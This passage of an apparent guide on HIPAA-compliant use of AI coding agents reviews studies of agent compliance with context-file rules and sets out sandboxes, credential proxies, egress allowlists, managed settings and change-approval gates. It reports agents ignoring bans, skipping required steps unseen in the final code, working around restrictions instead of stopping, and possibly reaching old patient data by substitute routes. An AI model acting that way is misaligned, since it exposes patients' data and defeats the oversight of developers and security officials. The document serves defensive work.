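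How much the file helped depended on the kind of rule. Agents followed about 84% of the rules on programming style without it and barely more with it, presumably because models already write in the usual style. Compliance with rules on commits, which differ from project to project, rose from around 60% without the file to almost 90% with it. Compliance with rules about AI-assisted work, such as disclosing which tools were used, rose only from 15–21% to 27–31%.

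Like the commit rules, a list of approved vendors is something the agent can't guess but can easily apply once it has the text. I expect giving the agent the list would help a good deal, but SWE-CC didn't test anything like this.

About half of the violations in solved runs (50.3%), such as skipping a required test run, appeared only in the record of the agent's actions. A reviewer who reads only the final code would miss them, and would also miss an agent opening a log that contains patient data.

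### The effect of wording

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of a single rule, which they added as the last line of the context file in 86 programming tasks from 10 projects. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The four wordings were a direct instruction, the same instruction with a reason (an audit system uses the marker), a conditional beginning "If you add or modify", and a prohibition on changing a function without adding the comment. The researchers ran each combination of agent, task and wording three times, and counted a session as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

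| Agent program and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The direct instruction worked best with both Claude models, although with Opus 5 it barely beat the version with a reason. The conditional instruction did significantly worse than those two styles in every row except the last, where almost nothing worked. Wording mattered more for Sonnet 5, the weaker Claude model, where the best and worst styles were 54 points apart, compared with 14 for Opus 5. Adding a reason made results worse with Sonnet 5 but better with gpt-oss-120b, so a team can't assume that a sentence tuned for one model will work for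 another.

I don't think the alarming results in the prohibition column carry over directly to HIPAA, though many privacy rules begin with "never". The tested sentence was a duty to add something, reworded as a double negative, and "never open the production logs" is much plainer. Tsuchida and colleagues also used only one sentence for each style, so the differences may come from those particular sentences. Still, rewording is easy, so the sample rule specifies which patients and logs to use. It also requires the word "none" in the pull request so that the duty to report applies to every change.

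Advice on the rest of the file is less settled. Anthropic says Claude follows specific, concise instructions more consistently. But a study by McMillan, which Tsuchida and colleagues cite, found that compliance did not depend on the file's length or structure, the rule's position in it, or the presence of conflicting rules.

### Rules that require the agent to stop

Rule 5 in the sample is the one that would have kept the reminder feature from sending appointments to an email company with no BAA, and agents have followed this kind of rule worst. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects that have rules about AI contributions. Some projects require contributors to disclose AI help or run certain checks, some ban AI contributions, and others reserve a critical step for a human.

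Without extra prompting, no agent declined to contribute to a project with a ban (0 of 118 valid runs) or left the reserved step to a human (0 of 37). When the context file quoted the ban word for word, only GPT-5.5 declined, in 3 of 30 runs.

Yang and colleagues also tried sending the agent a single message after it finished, naming the clause it had broken and asking for a fix. With that message, 90% to 100% of runs met the rules on required checks, depending on the agent. Compliance with the disclosure rules also rose, to between 55% and 97%, and the lowest figure came from a model that often named the wrong AI vendor. The message had little effect on violations of the bans, with agents withdrawing their work in at most 23% of the runs that broke one.

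These results favour rule 4 over rule 5. An agent that forgets to list its outside services will probably add the list when an automatic check fails, but one that should have stopped before adding a vendor may carry on.

The zeros probably exaggerate the problem for PHI. In that test, the developer asked for a contribution that the project had banned, so obeying the ban meant refusing the whole task. A PHI rule normally comes from the developer's own company, and the agent can still build the reminder with an approved email service. The human-only steps more closely match "stop and ask", but each agent had only nine or ten valid runs. Yang and colleagues calculate that 0 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate as high as one in three.

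Agents may also keep going when something other than a written rule blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases don't show how common the behaviour is. Rule 5 mentions refused connections as well as new services because of these cases.

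### How much weight a written rule can bear

A model may well take "these logs contain real patients" more seriously than a repository convention such as a marker comment, because its training has given it some idea of why medical privacy matters. But an agent that breaks a commit convention wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, while a single lapse with PHI can be a reportable breach, so a compliance rate that is good enough for an open-source project may be far too low for a clinic.

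Suppose ten developers each run four sessions a day and the agent follows a PHI rule 99% of the time, far above the 59.8% average that Voria and colleagues measured. If the rule comes up in every session, the company has two violations in a five-day week. If it comes up in one session in ten, the company has one violation about every five weeks.

The models in these studies are behind the best available in December 2026, and newer ones may do better, but improvement so far has been uneven. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and GPT-5.5 in 92%, yet neither declined banned work without a prompt. Opus 5 was more compliant than Sonnet 5 and less sensitive to wording. A model's general ability doesn't show which of a company's rules it will follow, so the company has to retest them after each upgrade.

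Written rules are still worth having. They take minutes to write and apply to every session, and agents in Voria and colleagues' sample followed more than half of their rules without a recorded exception. Written rules can also cover requirements that are hard to enforce through permissions, such as keeping the appointment type out of a reminder email.

The most useful line in a context file may be the one that names the approved vendors. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used tools named in a context file far more often than tools it left out. Claude Code often picks Resend when nobody names an email service, so naming one that has signed a BAA should prevent many bad choices. In the same experiment, context files raised the cost of a task by about 20%, which is small compared with the cost of a breach.

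The argument against relying on these rules is that agents can break them without anyone noticing. An agent can ignore rule 2 and still fix the bug and pass the tests, so the developer has no reason to check the session record. OCR has indicated that it expects measures that reduce risk in practice. A company's context file would be weak evidence of that unless the company could also show that agents follow it.

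For each rule, a team should ask what happens the first time an agent breaks it. If the agent leaves a service off the list in the pull request, a code check can catch the omission before release. But if the agent opens a log containing real patient data, the data reaches the model's host before anyone can stop it, so the company needs to keep that log where the agent's account can't read it.

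## Which technical limits hold when instructions fail?

Technical limits, unlike written rules, don't depend on the agent following instructions. But each limit covers only some of the ways PHI can leak, and several that protect a developer's session no longer apply once the finished code is running in the clinic.

### Keeping production data away from the agent

The simplest limit is to give the agent a login that can't reach real patient records. The company keeps the production database, its backups and its logs in a separate cloud account that the agent's login has no permission to access. The agent can't send the AI vendor records it can't read, so it doesn't matter whether the vendor's business associate agreement (BAA) covers the developer's code editor.

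According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read almost the whole computer, so they can still read a forgotten database copy in the developer's downloads folder. The company building the software has to delete such copies or block access to the folders that hold them.

Keeping real patient data from the agent, like any safeguard on what it reads, has no effect on where the finished code sends data. It makes work harder mainly during debugging, because some faults appear only with real data. Someone with access has to find the malformed record and describe the problem to the agent ("the date is missing in some rows"), or the company has to write a program to produce redacted logs.

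### Invented and de-identified test data

The agent still needs test data. Invented patient records are the safest choice. They describe no real person, so they aren't PHI and can go to any vendor. But if a developer copies the production table and changes the names, the copy is still PHI unless it meets HIPAA's de-identification standard.

HHS explains the two permitted methods of de-identification in guidance last reviewed in February 2025. Under *Safe Harbor*, the organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, IP addresses, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

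Safe Harbor is almost useless for testing the reminder feature because its date rule keeps only the year. An appointment on March 14, 2026 becomes "2026", so no test can check that a message goes out the day before the appointment.

Data can also fail Safe Harbor in ways that a quick search for names won't reveal. Initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number count as identifiers. So does a code made by hashing (scrambling) an email address without a secret key, because the recipient may be able to work out the original. Free text is harder still to de-identify, because a visit note can identify a patient without naming them, for example by describing them as a vice president of the state university. Web server logs usually contain IP addresses, so masking only names and emails doesn't de-identify the logs.

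The other method, *Expert Determination*, allows more detail. Someone with suitable statistical experience must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and document the analysis. For example, an expert could approve randomly shifted appointment dates, which would let the reminder tests work.

HHS sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" re-identification risk and requires no particular qualification of the expert who assesses it, so the result depends a good deal on who the expert is. Slightly more detailed data can single out far more people. HHS cites estimates that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

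An expert's determination also depends on who will receive the data and when. An expert who approved a dataset for ten developers on an internal server may not have considered an agent that sends it to a model's host. Some experts set an expiry date for their approval because more outside data becomes available for matching over time.

Data de-identified by either HIPAA method is no longer PHI, although HHS warns that the remaining risk of identification "is not zero". Before the software company de-identifies anything for the clinic, it should check that its BAA authorises the work. It also has to finish de-identifying the file before the agent receives it, because an agent that removes the names must first read them.

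### Isolated workspaces

In an isolated workspace, or *sandbox*, the operating system restricts which files a program can read or change and which network addresses it can reach. The restrictions apply to the program and everything it starts, so they hold no matter which command the model generates.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and encloses only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the developer's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also lists options that enclose the whole program. Of these, a separate sandbox runtime takes little effort to set up, a container takes more, and a virtual machine with its own operating system takes the most.

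A good sandbox stops an agent from altering other projects or reading files elsewhere on the machine, but Anthropic states that the files Claude reads go to the model's provider "with or without a sandbox". If the sandbox contains a log of real appointments, patient data still goes to the provider when the agent reads that log.

Some tools don't work inside a sandbox. Sandboxing also reduces speed, but Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the loss as minimal. A sandbox can also save time, because Claude Code can run commands inside it without stopping for approval. Frequent approval requests are risky because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve.

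### Credentials the agent never sees

Coding agents often work with the developer's own passwords and API keys. A *credential proxy* is a program outside the agent's workspace that holds the real keys. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy checks the request, attaches the key and forwards it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for code repositories that can check, before attaching the real GitHub token, that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch.

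If a proxy holds the keys, the agent can't copy them into a log, a source file or its conversation with the model. The proxy can also limit which vendors the agent uses. If the proxy has no key for Resend, the agent's test email fails, and the developer finds out about the new vendor before the software sends it any patient's address.

The agent can still do whatever the proxy permits. If the proxy attaches a database password that opens every patient's record, the agent can read all of those records without seeing the password.

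The proxy is another system to maintain. Claude Code's version has to decrypt each request to insert the key, so it handles any PHI in the request and belongs in the company's risk analysis. Some requests to Amazon's cloud fail because they carry signatures that the proxy can't recompute.

### Egress allowlists

An egress allowlist limits a machine or program to a list of permitted outside destinations. The company needs one around the agent's workspace and another around the running portal. The workspace allowlist would block a test email to Resend but would have no effect after deployment. The portal allowlist would make reminders to an unapproved company fail with an error on the first evening instead of disclosing appointments for months. Neither covers scripts that load in a patient's browser, so the portal also needs a *content security policy*, which the browser uses to limit the addresses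 a page may contact.

Administrators have to check how each sandbox treats an empty list of allowed destinations. In Claude Code's sandbox, an empty list means that no destination has been approved yet, whereas in the sandbox for Snowflake's coding agent, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, it permits every destination.

The main gap in a network allowlist is that an agent can still send patient data to a permitted destination. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the destination's name but doesn't inspect the encrypted content. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. If developers allow GitHub for storing code, the agent can also put patient data in a GitHub bug report, and the allowlist will permit both connections.

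General-purpose lists of allowed domains widen the gap. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) published the list of 205 domains they used to test coding agents, which they adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The list includes Sentry, the error tracker from the reminder example. A health company that adopted this list for its portal would have permitted the disclosure in that example in advance.

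A proxy that decrypts traffic can search it for phone numbers or diagnoses, and Anthropic recommends using one when a company needs stronger guarantees. But an approved email service is supposed to receive patients' email addresses, so finding one in the traffic doesn't show a violation. The purpose of a transfer is even harder to check, because sending the same patient list to the same company under the same BAA may be lawful for appointment reminders but unlawful for an advertisement. A person or a separate test therefore has to compare the code with the approved data flow.

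### Settings that developers can't change

A limit that each developer can switch off is close to a written rule. Many agents therefore accept settings from an administrator that override the developer's own. A managed settings file for Claude Code might contain this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(//srv/clinic-data/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
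    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first rule blocks a folder of patient data. The next three settings turn the sandbox on, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and prevent the agent from rerunning a blocked command outside it. The last two allow connections only to the registry from which JavaScript projects download libraries, and stop developers from adding other destinations. Administrators can also ban particular commands, but these bans match the command's text. For network control that doesn't depend on wording, Anthropic points administrators to the domain lock.

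Managed settings don't reach every session. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, cloud sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read a policy file on the developer's computer. Sessions that use Claude through another cloud provider don't fetch the policy an administrator sets in Anthropic's web console. Console changes can take an hour to reach a running session.

By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others without a warning. If a company uses both the file and the console, an administrator who sets one minor preference in the console could therefore disable most of the file above. The domain lock would still apply, because Anthropic lists it as an exception, but the setting that turns on the sandbox would be ignored. The lock covers only sandboxed commands, so it would do little without that setting. Running `/status` on a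 developer's machine shows which source is in use.

These settings mostly add administrative work, with some inconvenience for developers. For example, the sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so Claude Code won't start there under them unless the developer installs a Linux environment.

### Cloud-account rules

An agent with permission to deploy software can usually create new cloud services too. The large cloud providers let an administrator set rules that override the permissions of individual logins. Amazon calls its version *service control policies*. The administrator can use these rules to block every service that the provider's BAA doesn't cover.

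Suppose the software company's BAA with its cloud provider covers storage and messaging but not a new translation service. If the agent tries to add translation to the portal, the provider refuses the request, even if the developer has approved the code. An egress allowlist is too coarse to enforce this limit. The list that Davidovich and colleagues used allows every address under amazonaws.com, including services the BAA doesn't cover and accounts that don't belong to the company.

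These rules don't check how the agent configures a covered service, so it could still make a storage folder public unless another rule forbids that. They also don't affect vendors outside the cloud account, such as Resend. The administrator has to update the rules whenever the BAA's list changes, and the agent's login must not have permission to edit them.

### Four layers at a health technology company

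*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how a health technology company combined several of these limits for nine AI agents that could run commands, query databases and send messages. The table shows the four layers of defence and the Security Rule provisions that Maiti assigned to the threats those layers address.

| Layer | Threat | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that intercepts requests to the operating system (gVisor) | An agent runs harmful commands | Access control, § 164.312(a); information access management, § 164.308(a)(4) |
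| Credential proxy beside each agent | Keys leak | Access control, § 164.312(a) |
| Egress allowlist for each type of agent | Data goes to an outside server | Transmission security, § 164.312(e) |
| Labels that mark messages and documents as trusted or untrusted | An agent obeys instructions hidden in outside text | Access control, § 164.312(a); security awareness and training, § 164.308(a)(5) |

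Only the first three are technical limits that hold when instructions fail. The labels work only if the model follows instructions about how to treat them, and Maiti calls that layer the most brittle.

The mapping is Maiti's interpretation and loose in places. The transmission security standard, for example, doesn't govern who may receive the data. Maiti also lists database access as a threat and mentions row and column limits and query logs as safeguards, but none of the four layers provides them. An agent with a lawful connection to the patient database could still retrieve far more than its task needs.

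The sandbox's reported overhead is small. It added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model's reply. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer. Maiti considers this unimportant because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, but the slowdown might matter more for a coding agent that runs a large test suite many times a day.

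The allowlists need regular upkeep. Outside services change their network addresses, so someone has to update the rules or install software that tracks the changes. Developers also need temporary exceptions when they try something new. Even the sample lists seem to need review. The fleet uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but the lists permit Anthropic's own address, and the two routes need different BAAs. The list for operations agents includes Slack and Telegram, where a permitted message could contain a patient's name.

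Maiti works for the company and founded a security firm, nFactor Technologies, so the favourable account comes from someone with an interest in the result. Maiti did not compare the fleet with agents that lacked the controls. Maiti also checked the layers on paper against eleven case studies from another team's experiments and judged that they directly mitigated nine, but published no results from repeating the attacks on the fleet.

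The paper also doesn't make clear how long the full design was in use. Maiti reports a 90-day deployment, but the dated stages run only from February 3 to March 11, 2026, and Maiti calls the four-layer system the "current migration target". The server image from March 9 had logging and some filtering of outbound traffic, but not the sandbox, credential proxy or per-agent allowlists. The paper provides a useful design and useful estimates of overhead, but only weak evidence that the design prevents disclosures.

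### What the limits cost developers

Developers often object that restrictions make agents slower and less useful. In August 2026, Davidovich and colleagues released Boundary-Bench, which measures that cost. They ran 12 models, each in a coding agent program, on the 89 command-line tasks of an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

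- **Control:** full administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** no administrator rights, with the network and files still open.
- **NIST-derived high:** the 205-domain allowlist, read-only system folders and a stricter lock on privileges.

The restrictions correspond to security controls in the US government's catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, though the researchers don't claim that the set-up complies with it. The operating system enforced the restrictions, and nobody told the agents about them in advance. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the cost of running all 89 tasks once.

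| Model | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9%, $46 | 72.3%, $50 | 74.2%, $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9%, $13 | 56.6%, $14 | 53.9%, $15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0%, $316 | 65.9%, $318 | 67.8%, $375 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5%, $215 | 68.2%, $213 | 65.2%, $290 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4%, $114 | 60.3%, $136 | 55.1%, $138 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0%, $46 | 73.0%, $82 | 74.9%, $123 |
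| Average of all 12 | 74%, $83 | 61%, $94 | 59%, $110 |

Every model succeeded less often and cost more under the strictest policy than with no restrictions. Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167%. On average, most of the drop in success came when administrator rights were removed. The allowlist and other restrictions lowered the success rate by only about two more points.

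Part of the drop was unavoidable because seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, six of them because their instructions required changes to protected folders. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

When the system refused an action, some agents retried, some looked for another permitted route and some gave up. Agents gave up early in only 2.4% of runs without restrictions and 2.7% under the strictest policy. Most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or finished with a wrong solution. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 refusals, although some came from installers that retry automatically.

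On two tasks examined more closely with GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical cost roughly tripled. Nearly all of the increase came from agents that rebuilt missing tools or found substitute data within the rules. That persistence is useful in a benchmark, but in a health project, an agent that can't reach the data it needs might use an old copy of the patient database instead. This is another reason to delete such copies first.

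The productivity objection therefore holds for some tasks but is weak for others. For 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and costs rose to about 2.6 times what they had been. The sums are modest in either case. For Opus 5, the average cost of a task rose from $2.42 to $3.26, not counting the developer's time.

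Boundary-Bench measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but didn't test how well they protect data. The researchers work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study. None of the tasks came from a health company, and many involved installing or compiling unusual software, which may be harder on a restricted machine than adding a feature to a clinic's portal.

Before restricting any agent, a software company can estimate how much the restrictions would hinder one by building the portal and running its tests inside the restricted workspace without an agent. If something fails because a tool is missing, an administrator can install the tool in the workspace in advance. Once the build and tests pass, the restrictions probably won't hinder the agent much on routine work.

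## How should changes made by agents be approved and recorded?

Even when an agent can't access production records, someone still has to decide whether its code may go live, and the company may have to show years later who decided and why. Software companies call this process of approving and recording changes *change management* or *change control*.

### Where the duty comes from

HIPAA has no clause titled "change approval" or "change recording", but the duty to do both follows from parts of the Security Rule that assume an organisation knows when its systems change. An organisation can't keep risks to ePHI at a reasonable level if any change might remove a safeguard unnoticed. It also can't evaluate its safeguards after an operational change, or update its documentation, if nobody has noticed the change. § 164.306(e) also requires organisations to review their security measures and modify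 them as needed. Under § 164.308(a)(2), each organisation must name a *security official* responsible for its security policies, who is the obvious person to approve the riskiest changes.

*Implementing the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Security Rule* (Marron, 2024) turns these duties into practical questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guide, also known as SP 800-66 Rev. 2, with a contribution from a member of OCR's staff. The guide recommends deciding in advance which changes affect the security of ePHI, and whether to evaluate them before, during or after the change. One question is whether a change management process identifies such changes and notifies the right people. The guide also recommends recording any risk the organisation decides to accept, with the justification. Following it is voluntary and doesn't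 guarantee compliance.

Changes by coding agents should be evaluated before they are made. WellPoint's unevaluated upgrade was a single event, but an agent can build a dozen changes on top of a faulty one before a later evaluation finds the fault.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) gives more detail. Federal agencies must follow this catalogue, and other organisations may. Three of its controls deal directly with change, and each has optional enhancements for systems that need more protection.

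| Control | What it requires | Useful enhancements | In the clinic's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which types of change need approval, approve or reject each one with its security and privacy effects in mind, and keep records | Block a change until the approvals arrive; test it first | The deployment system refuses an unapproved version |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse the security and privacy effects before making the change | Use a separate test environment; verify the safeguards afterwards | Someone checks what a new email service would receive |
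| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Let only qualified and authorised people start changes | Require two people to approve; limit who can alter production | The agent's account can propose code but can't deploy it |

NIST leaves blanks in these controls for each organisation to fill in, such as how long to keep the records and which components need two approvals. CM-3 also calls for a group to oversee changes, and an enhancement adds security and privacy staff to it. In a ten-person company, the group could be one developer and the security official, meeting for half an hour a week.

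### What the proposed Security Rule would add

The pending revision of the Security Rule would turn much of this into law if HHS finalised it as proposed.

According to the law firm Bradley's summary, *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025), the current rule doesn't require a formal technology inventory. The proposed inventory would list the hardware, software, media and data that can create, receive, maintain or transmit ePHI. The Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require the organisation to update the inventory and the ePHI map at least every 12 months, and whenever a change in its environment or operations may affect ePHI. Its examples of such changes include adopting new technology and installing an update or patch.

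The proposal would require the organisation to evaluate in writing, before such a change, whether it may affect ePHI. The current evaluation standard doesn't expressly require a written evaluation or say that it must come first. Read literally, the proposal could require a separate written evaluation for every library update that an agent installs in the portal. Nobody could write these by hand for fifty changes a day. A short form that the agent fills in and a program checks might be enough for harmless updates, but it is unknown whether OCR would accept one.

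The proposal would also require a unique identifier for each "technology asset", not only for each user, which would probably rule out running an agent under a developer's login. Every business associate would have to verify in writing each year that it has the required technical safeguards, so each vendor that an agent adds would create a yearly task for the software company.

Some of the proposed duties would be hard to test automatically. The EHR Association objected in November 2026 that the proposal requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A program can only check for a specific setting, so the company would have to choose a standard itself and record the choice.

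### Sorting changes by their effect on PHI

If every change needs the security official's approval, the official will soon be approving changes unread. It is better to sort changes by what they do to PHI and to spend people's time on the dangerous ones. A company could start with this scheme:

| Class | Examples | Who approves | Evidence | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PHI effect | Layout of a public page; a new test with invented patients | A developer, for the whole day's batch | Passing tests, and a scan that finds no new destination, permission or use of patient data | Write, test and merge the change |
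| Within an approved flow | Clearer wording in a reminder; a faster appointment query | A developer who didn't request the change | The same, plus the name of the approved flow and a test run showing the same data going to the same place | Write the change, test it and put it on the test system |
| New flow or permission | A new destination, vendor or data element; wider access to a folder; an upgrade to the login library | A second developer and the security official | A data-flow declaration, a BAA where needed, an impact analysis and a record of test traffic | Draft the code and the declaration, using invented patients |

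Adding the word "dermatology" to a reminder email counts as a new data flow, even if it looks like a wording change, because the email service would receive a data element it hasn't had before. A login upgrade needs the strictest approval because it can change who gets in without changing any permission setting.

The agent may suggest a class for a change, but it shouldn't make the final decision. A program can move the change to a stricter class when it finds a new library, an altered infrastructure file or a new outside address, but only a person should be able to move it to a less strict one.

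Additional rules apply if the software is a medical device, which includes a program that looks for tumours in scans but not one that only sends ordinary appointment reminders. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires the manufacturer of a cleared device to obtain a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. If an agent adjusts the threshold at which a tumour-detection program reports a tumour, the change may need the FDA's permission even if it doesn't affect where PHI goes.

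### A new email vendor, gate by gate

Suppose the clinic's reminders go out through an email service that has signed a BAA, but many arrive late. A developer at the software company wants to switch to another service, which we'll call Northmail. The switch creates a new flow, so it has to pass eight gates.

First, a person makes the **request**. The developer records the problem, the proposed solution and the reason for it. The agent can compare vendors, but it can't open an account or accept a vendor's terms.

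Next comes the **data-flow declaration**. The agent can draft it from the code:

```
flow:        appointment-reminder-northmail
data:        first_name, email, clinic_name, appointment_time
source:      appointments database
destination: api.northmail.example
purpose:     remind patients the day before an appointment
contract:    none yet
safeguards:  encrypted connection; Northmail deletes messages after 7 days
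status:      proposed
```

The "contract" line is blocking the change. The security official has to confirm that Northmail will sign a BAA for the plan the company intends to buy, and that the BAA covers the sending feature. Its terms must also be at least as strict as those in the clinic's own BAA. Once both parties have signed, the official enters the date and changes the status to "approved". The agent's account can propose entries but not approve them.

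The **automated policy tests** use *policy as code*, meaning compliance rules written as programs that can test or block a change. This rule, in the programming language Python, rejects an unregistered destination:

```python
def check_destinations(outbound_calls, approved_flows):
    errors = []
    for call in outbound_calls:
        flow = approved_flows.get(call.destination)
        if flow is None:
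            errors.append(f"{call.destination} is not an approved destination")
        elif not call.fields <= flow.fields:
            errors.append(f"{call.destination} would receive unapproved data")
    return errors
```

The rule looks up each destination in the list of approved flows and returns an error if the destination isn't listed or if the code would send a data field that the flow doesn't include. (`<=` tests whether one set of fields is contained in another.) Any error blocks the merge.

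The test fails while Northmail's status is "proposed". After the official approves the flow, the test fails again because the agent's code sends Northmail the whole appointment record, including the type of visit. The agent cuts the message down to the four approved fields, and the test passes.

The rule is easy to write, but the list of outbound calls is harder to produce because a vendor's library often contains the address, and the portal's own code may contain only `northmail.send(message)`. The scanner therefore has to recognise vendors' libraries as well as web addresses. The company needs similar tests for infrastructure as code, the text files that define its servers and permissions. These tests can reject a public storage folder or an unencrypted database before the cloud provider creates it.

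For the **independent review**, a second developer reads the declaration and the *diff*, which lists the lines that the change adds or removes. The reviewer looks for problems that the scanner can't judge, such as whether the message is still a reminder or has become an advertisement, and whether the portal writes the patient's details to a log if Northmail rejects an address.

The change then goes to **staging**, a copy of the portal that holds only invented patients. NIST's enhancement to CM-4 requires enough separation to keep production information from reaching the test environment by accident. The team sends a batch of reminders and records all outbound traffic. It also enters a malformed date to crash the function, because an error report may carry the appointment to a vendor other than Northmail.

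In the **human release** that follows, the second developer and the security official approve the exact version the team tested, and the deployment system blocks the change until both have approved it. If the agent edits the code afterwards, even to correct a comment, the approvals lapse. Once both approvals are in place, a person starts the release, adds Northmail to the portal's egress allowlist and installs the production API key. The agent's account can't do any of these things.

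The **post-release check** takes place on the first evening, when someone compares the portal's actual traffic with the declaration and confirms that nothing still goes to the old service. The company also updates its risk analysis and its record of data flows.

**Rollback** returns the portal to its previous version if something goes wrong. Here the previous version sends reminders through the old email service, so the company shouldn't end its BAA with that service until it is confident in Northmail. It can then close the old account and have the service return or destroy the PHI. Rolling back stops further disclosures but doesn't retrieve messages that Northmail has already received. If those messages included the type of visit, the company has to handle the release as a security incident and work out whether it was a reportable breach.

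A change that doesn't affect PHI can pass the same gates in minutes. Its PHI effect is declared as "none", the tests don't contradict that, a second agent reviews the code, and a developer releases the change with the rest of the day's batch.

### When one agent writes and another reviews

*Separation of duties* means that no one can both make a risky change and approve it. A second agent as approver provides some separation, but less than a second person does. NIST's dual authorisation enhancement calls for two qualified individuals who are accountable for the change. A coding agent can't be accountable under HIPAA, so approvals from two agents don't meet that standard.

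The two agents may also miss the same fault. If a model routinely picks Resend for email, another session of that model may not flag it in the code. Using a different company's model for the review may help, but it is probably more useful to give the reviewer the list of approved flows and ask it to name every data recipient that isn't on it.

The reviewing agent should have its own account, with permission to read the change but not edit it. It should see the diff and the declaration but not the writing agent's conversation, which may contain a persuasive argument that the change is harmless. The writing agent must not be able to alter the policy tests or the reviewer's instructions. A developer who runs both agents and can overrule the reviewer still controls the whole change.

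Letting a reviewing agent reject any change is reasonable, because a mistaken rejection only causes a delay. Its approval should be final only if a program has also found that the change does not affect PHI. The reviewing agent needs the same BAA check as the agent that wrote the code.

### What the record should hold

For each change, the company should be able to retrieve six things:

| Item | What to keep for the Northmail change | What it is for |
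|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer's request and the version of the context file | Shows whether a person asked for the new vendor |
| Model and version | The exact model name, and the version of the agent program | Finds other changes by the same model if it proves to have a recurring fault |
| Tools | Active connectors, permissions and sandbox settings | Shows what data the agent could have reached |
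| Diff | The changed lines and the identifier of the released version | Proves that the approved code and the released code are the same |
| Approver | The names of the second developer and the security official, with times | Shows who is accountable |
| Reason | "Late reminders; BAA signed December 1; visit type removed" | Explains the decision to someone who wasn't there |

The deployment system should collect most of these details automatically, since people forget and an agent's summary of its own session may be wrong. The approver should personally write a reason more specific than "Looks good", so that an investigator can understand the decision years later.

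The Security Rule's six-year retention period applies to documents the rule requires, and it isn't clear whether every prompt is one of them. Keeping the whole record for six years removes the need to decide. But if a developer pasted an error message containing a patient's email address into the prompt, the record is itself ePHI and has to stay inside the compliance boundary, with restricted access.

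### More changes than people can review

These approvals depend on people having time to read what they approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where people had less and less time to do this. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

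Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI tools and attributed about a 1.5-fold gain to AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so it may not have been due to AI. Whatever the cause, total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

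The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

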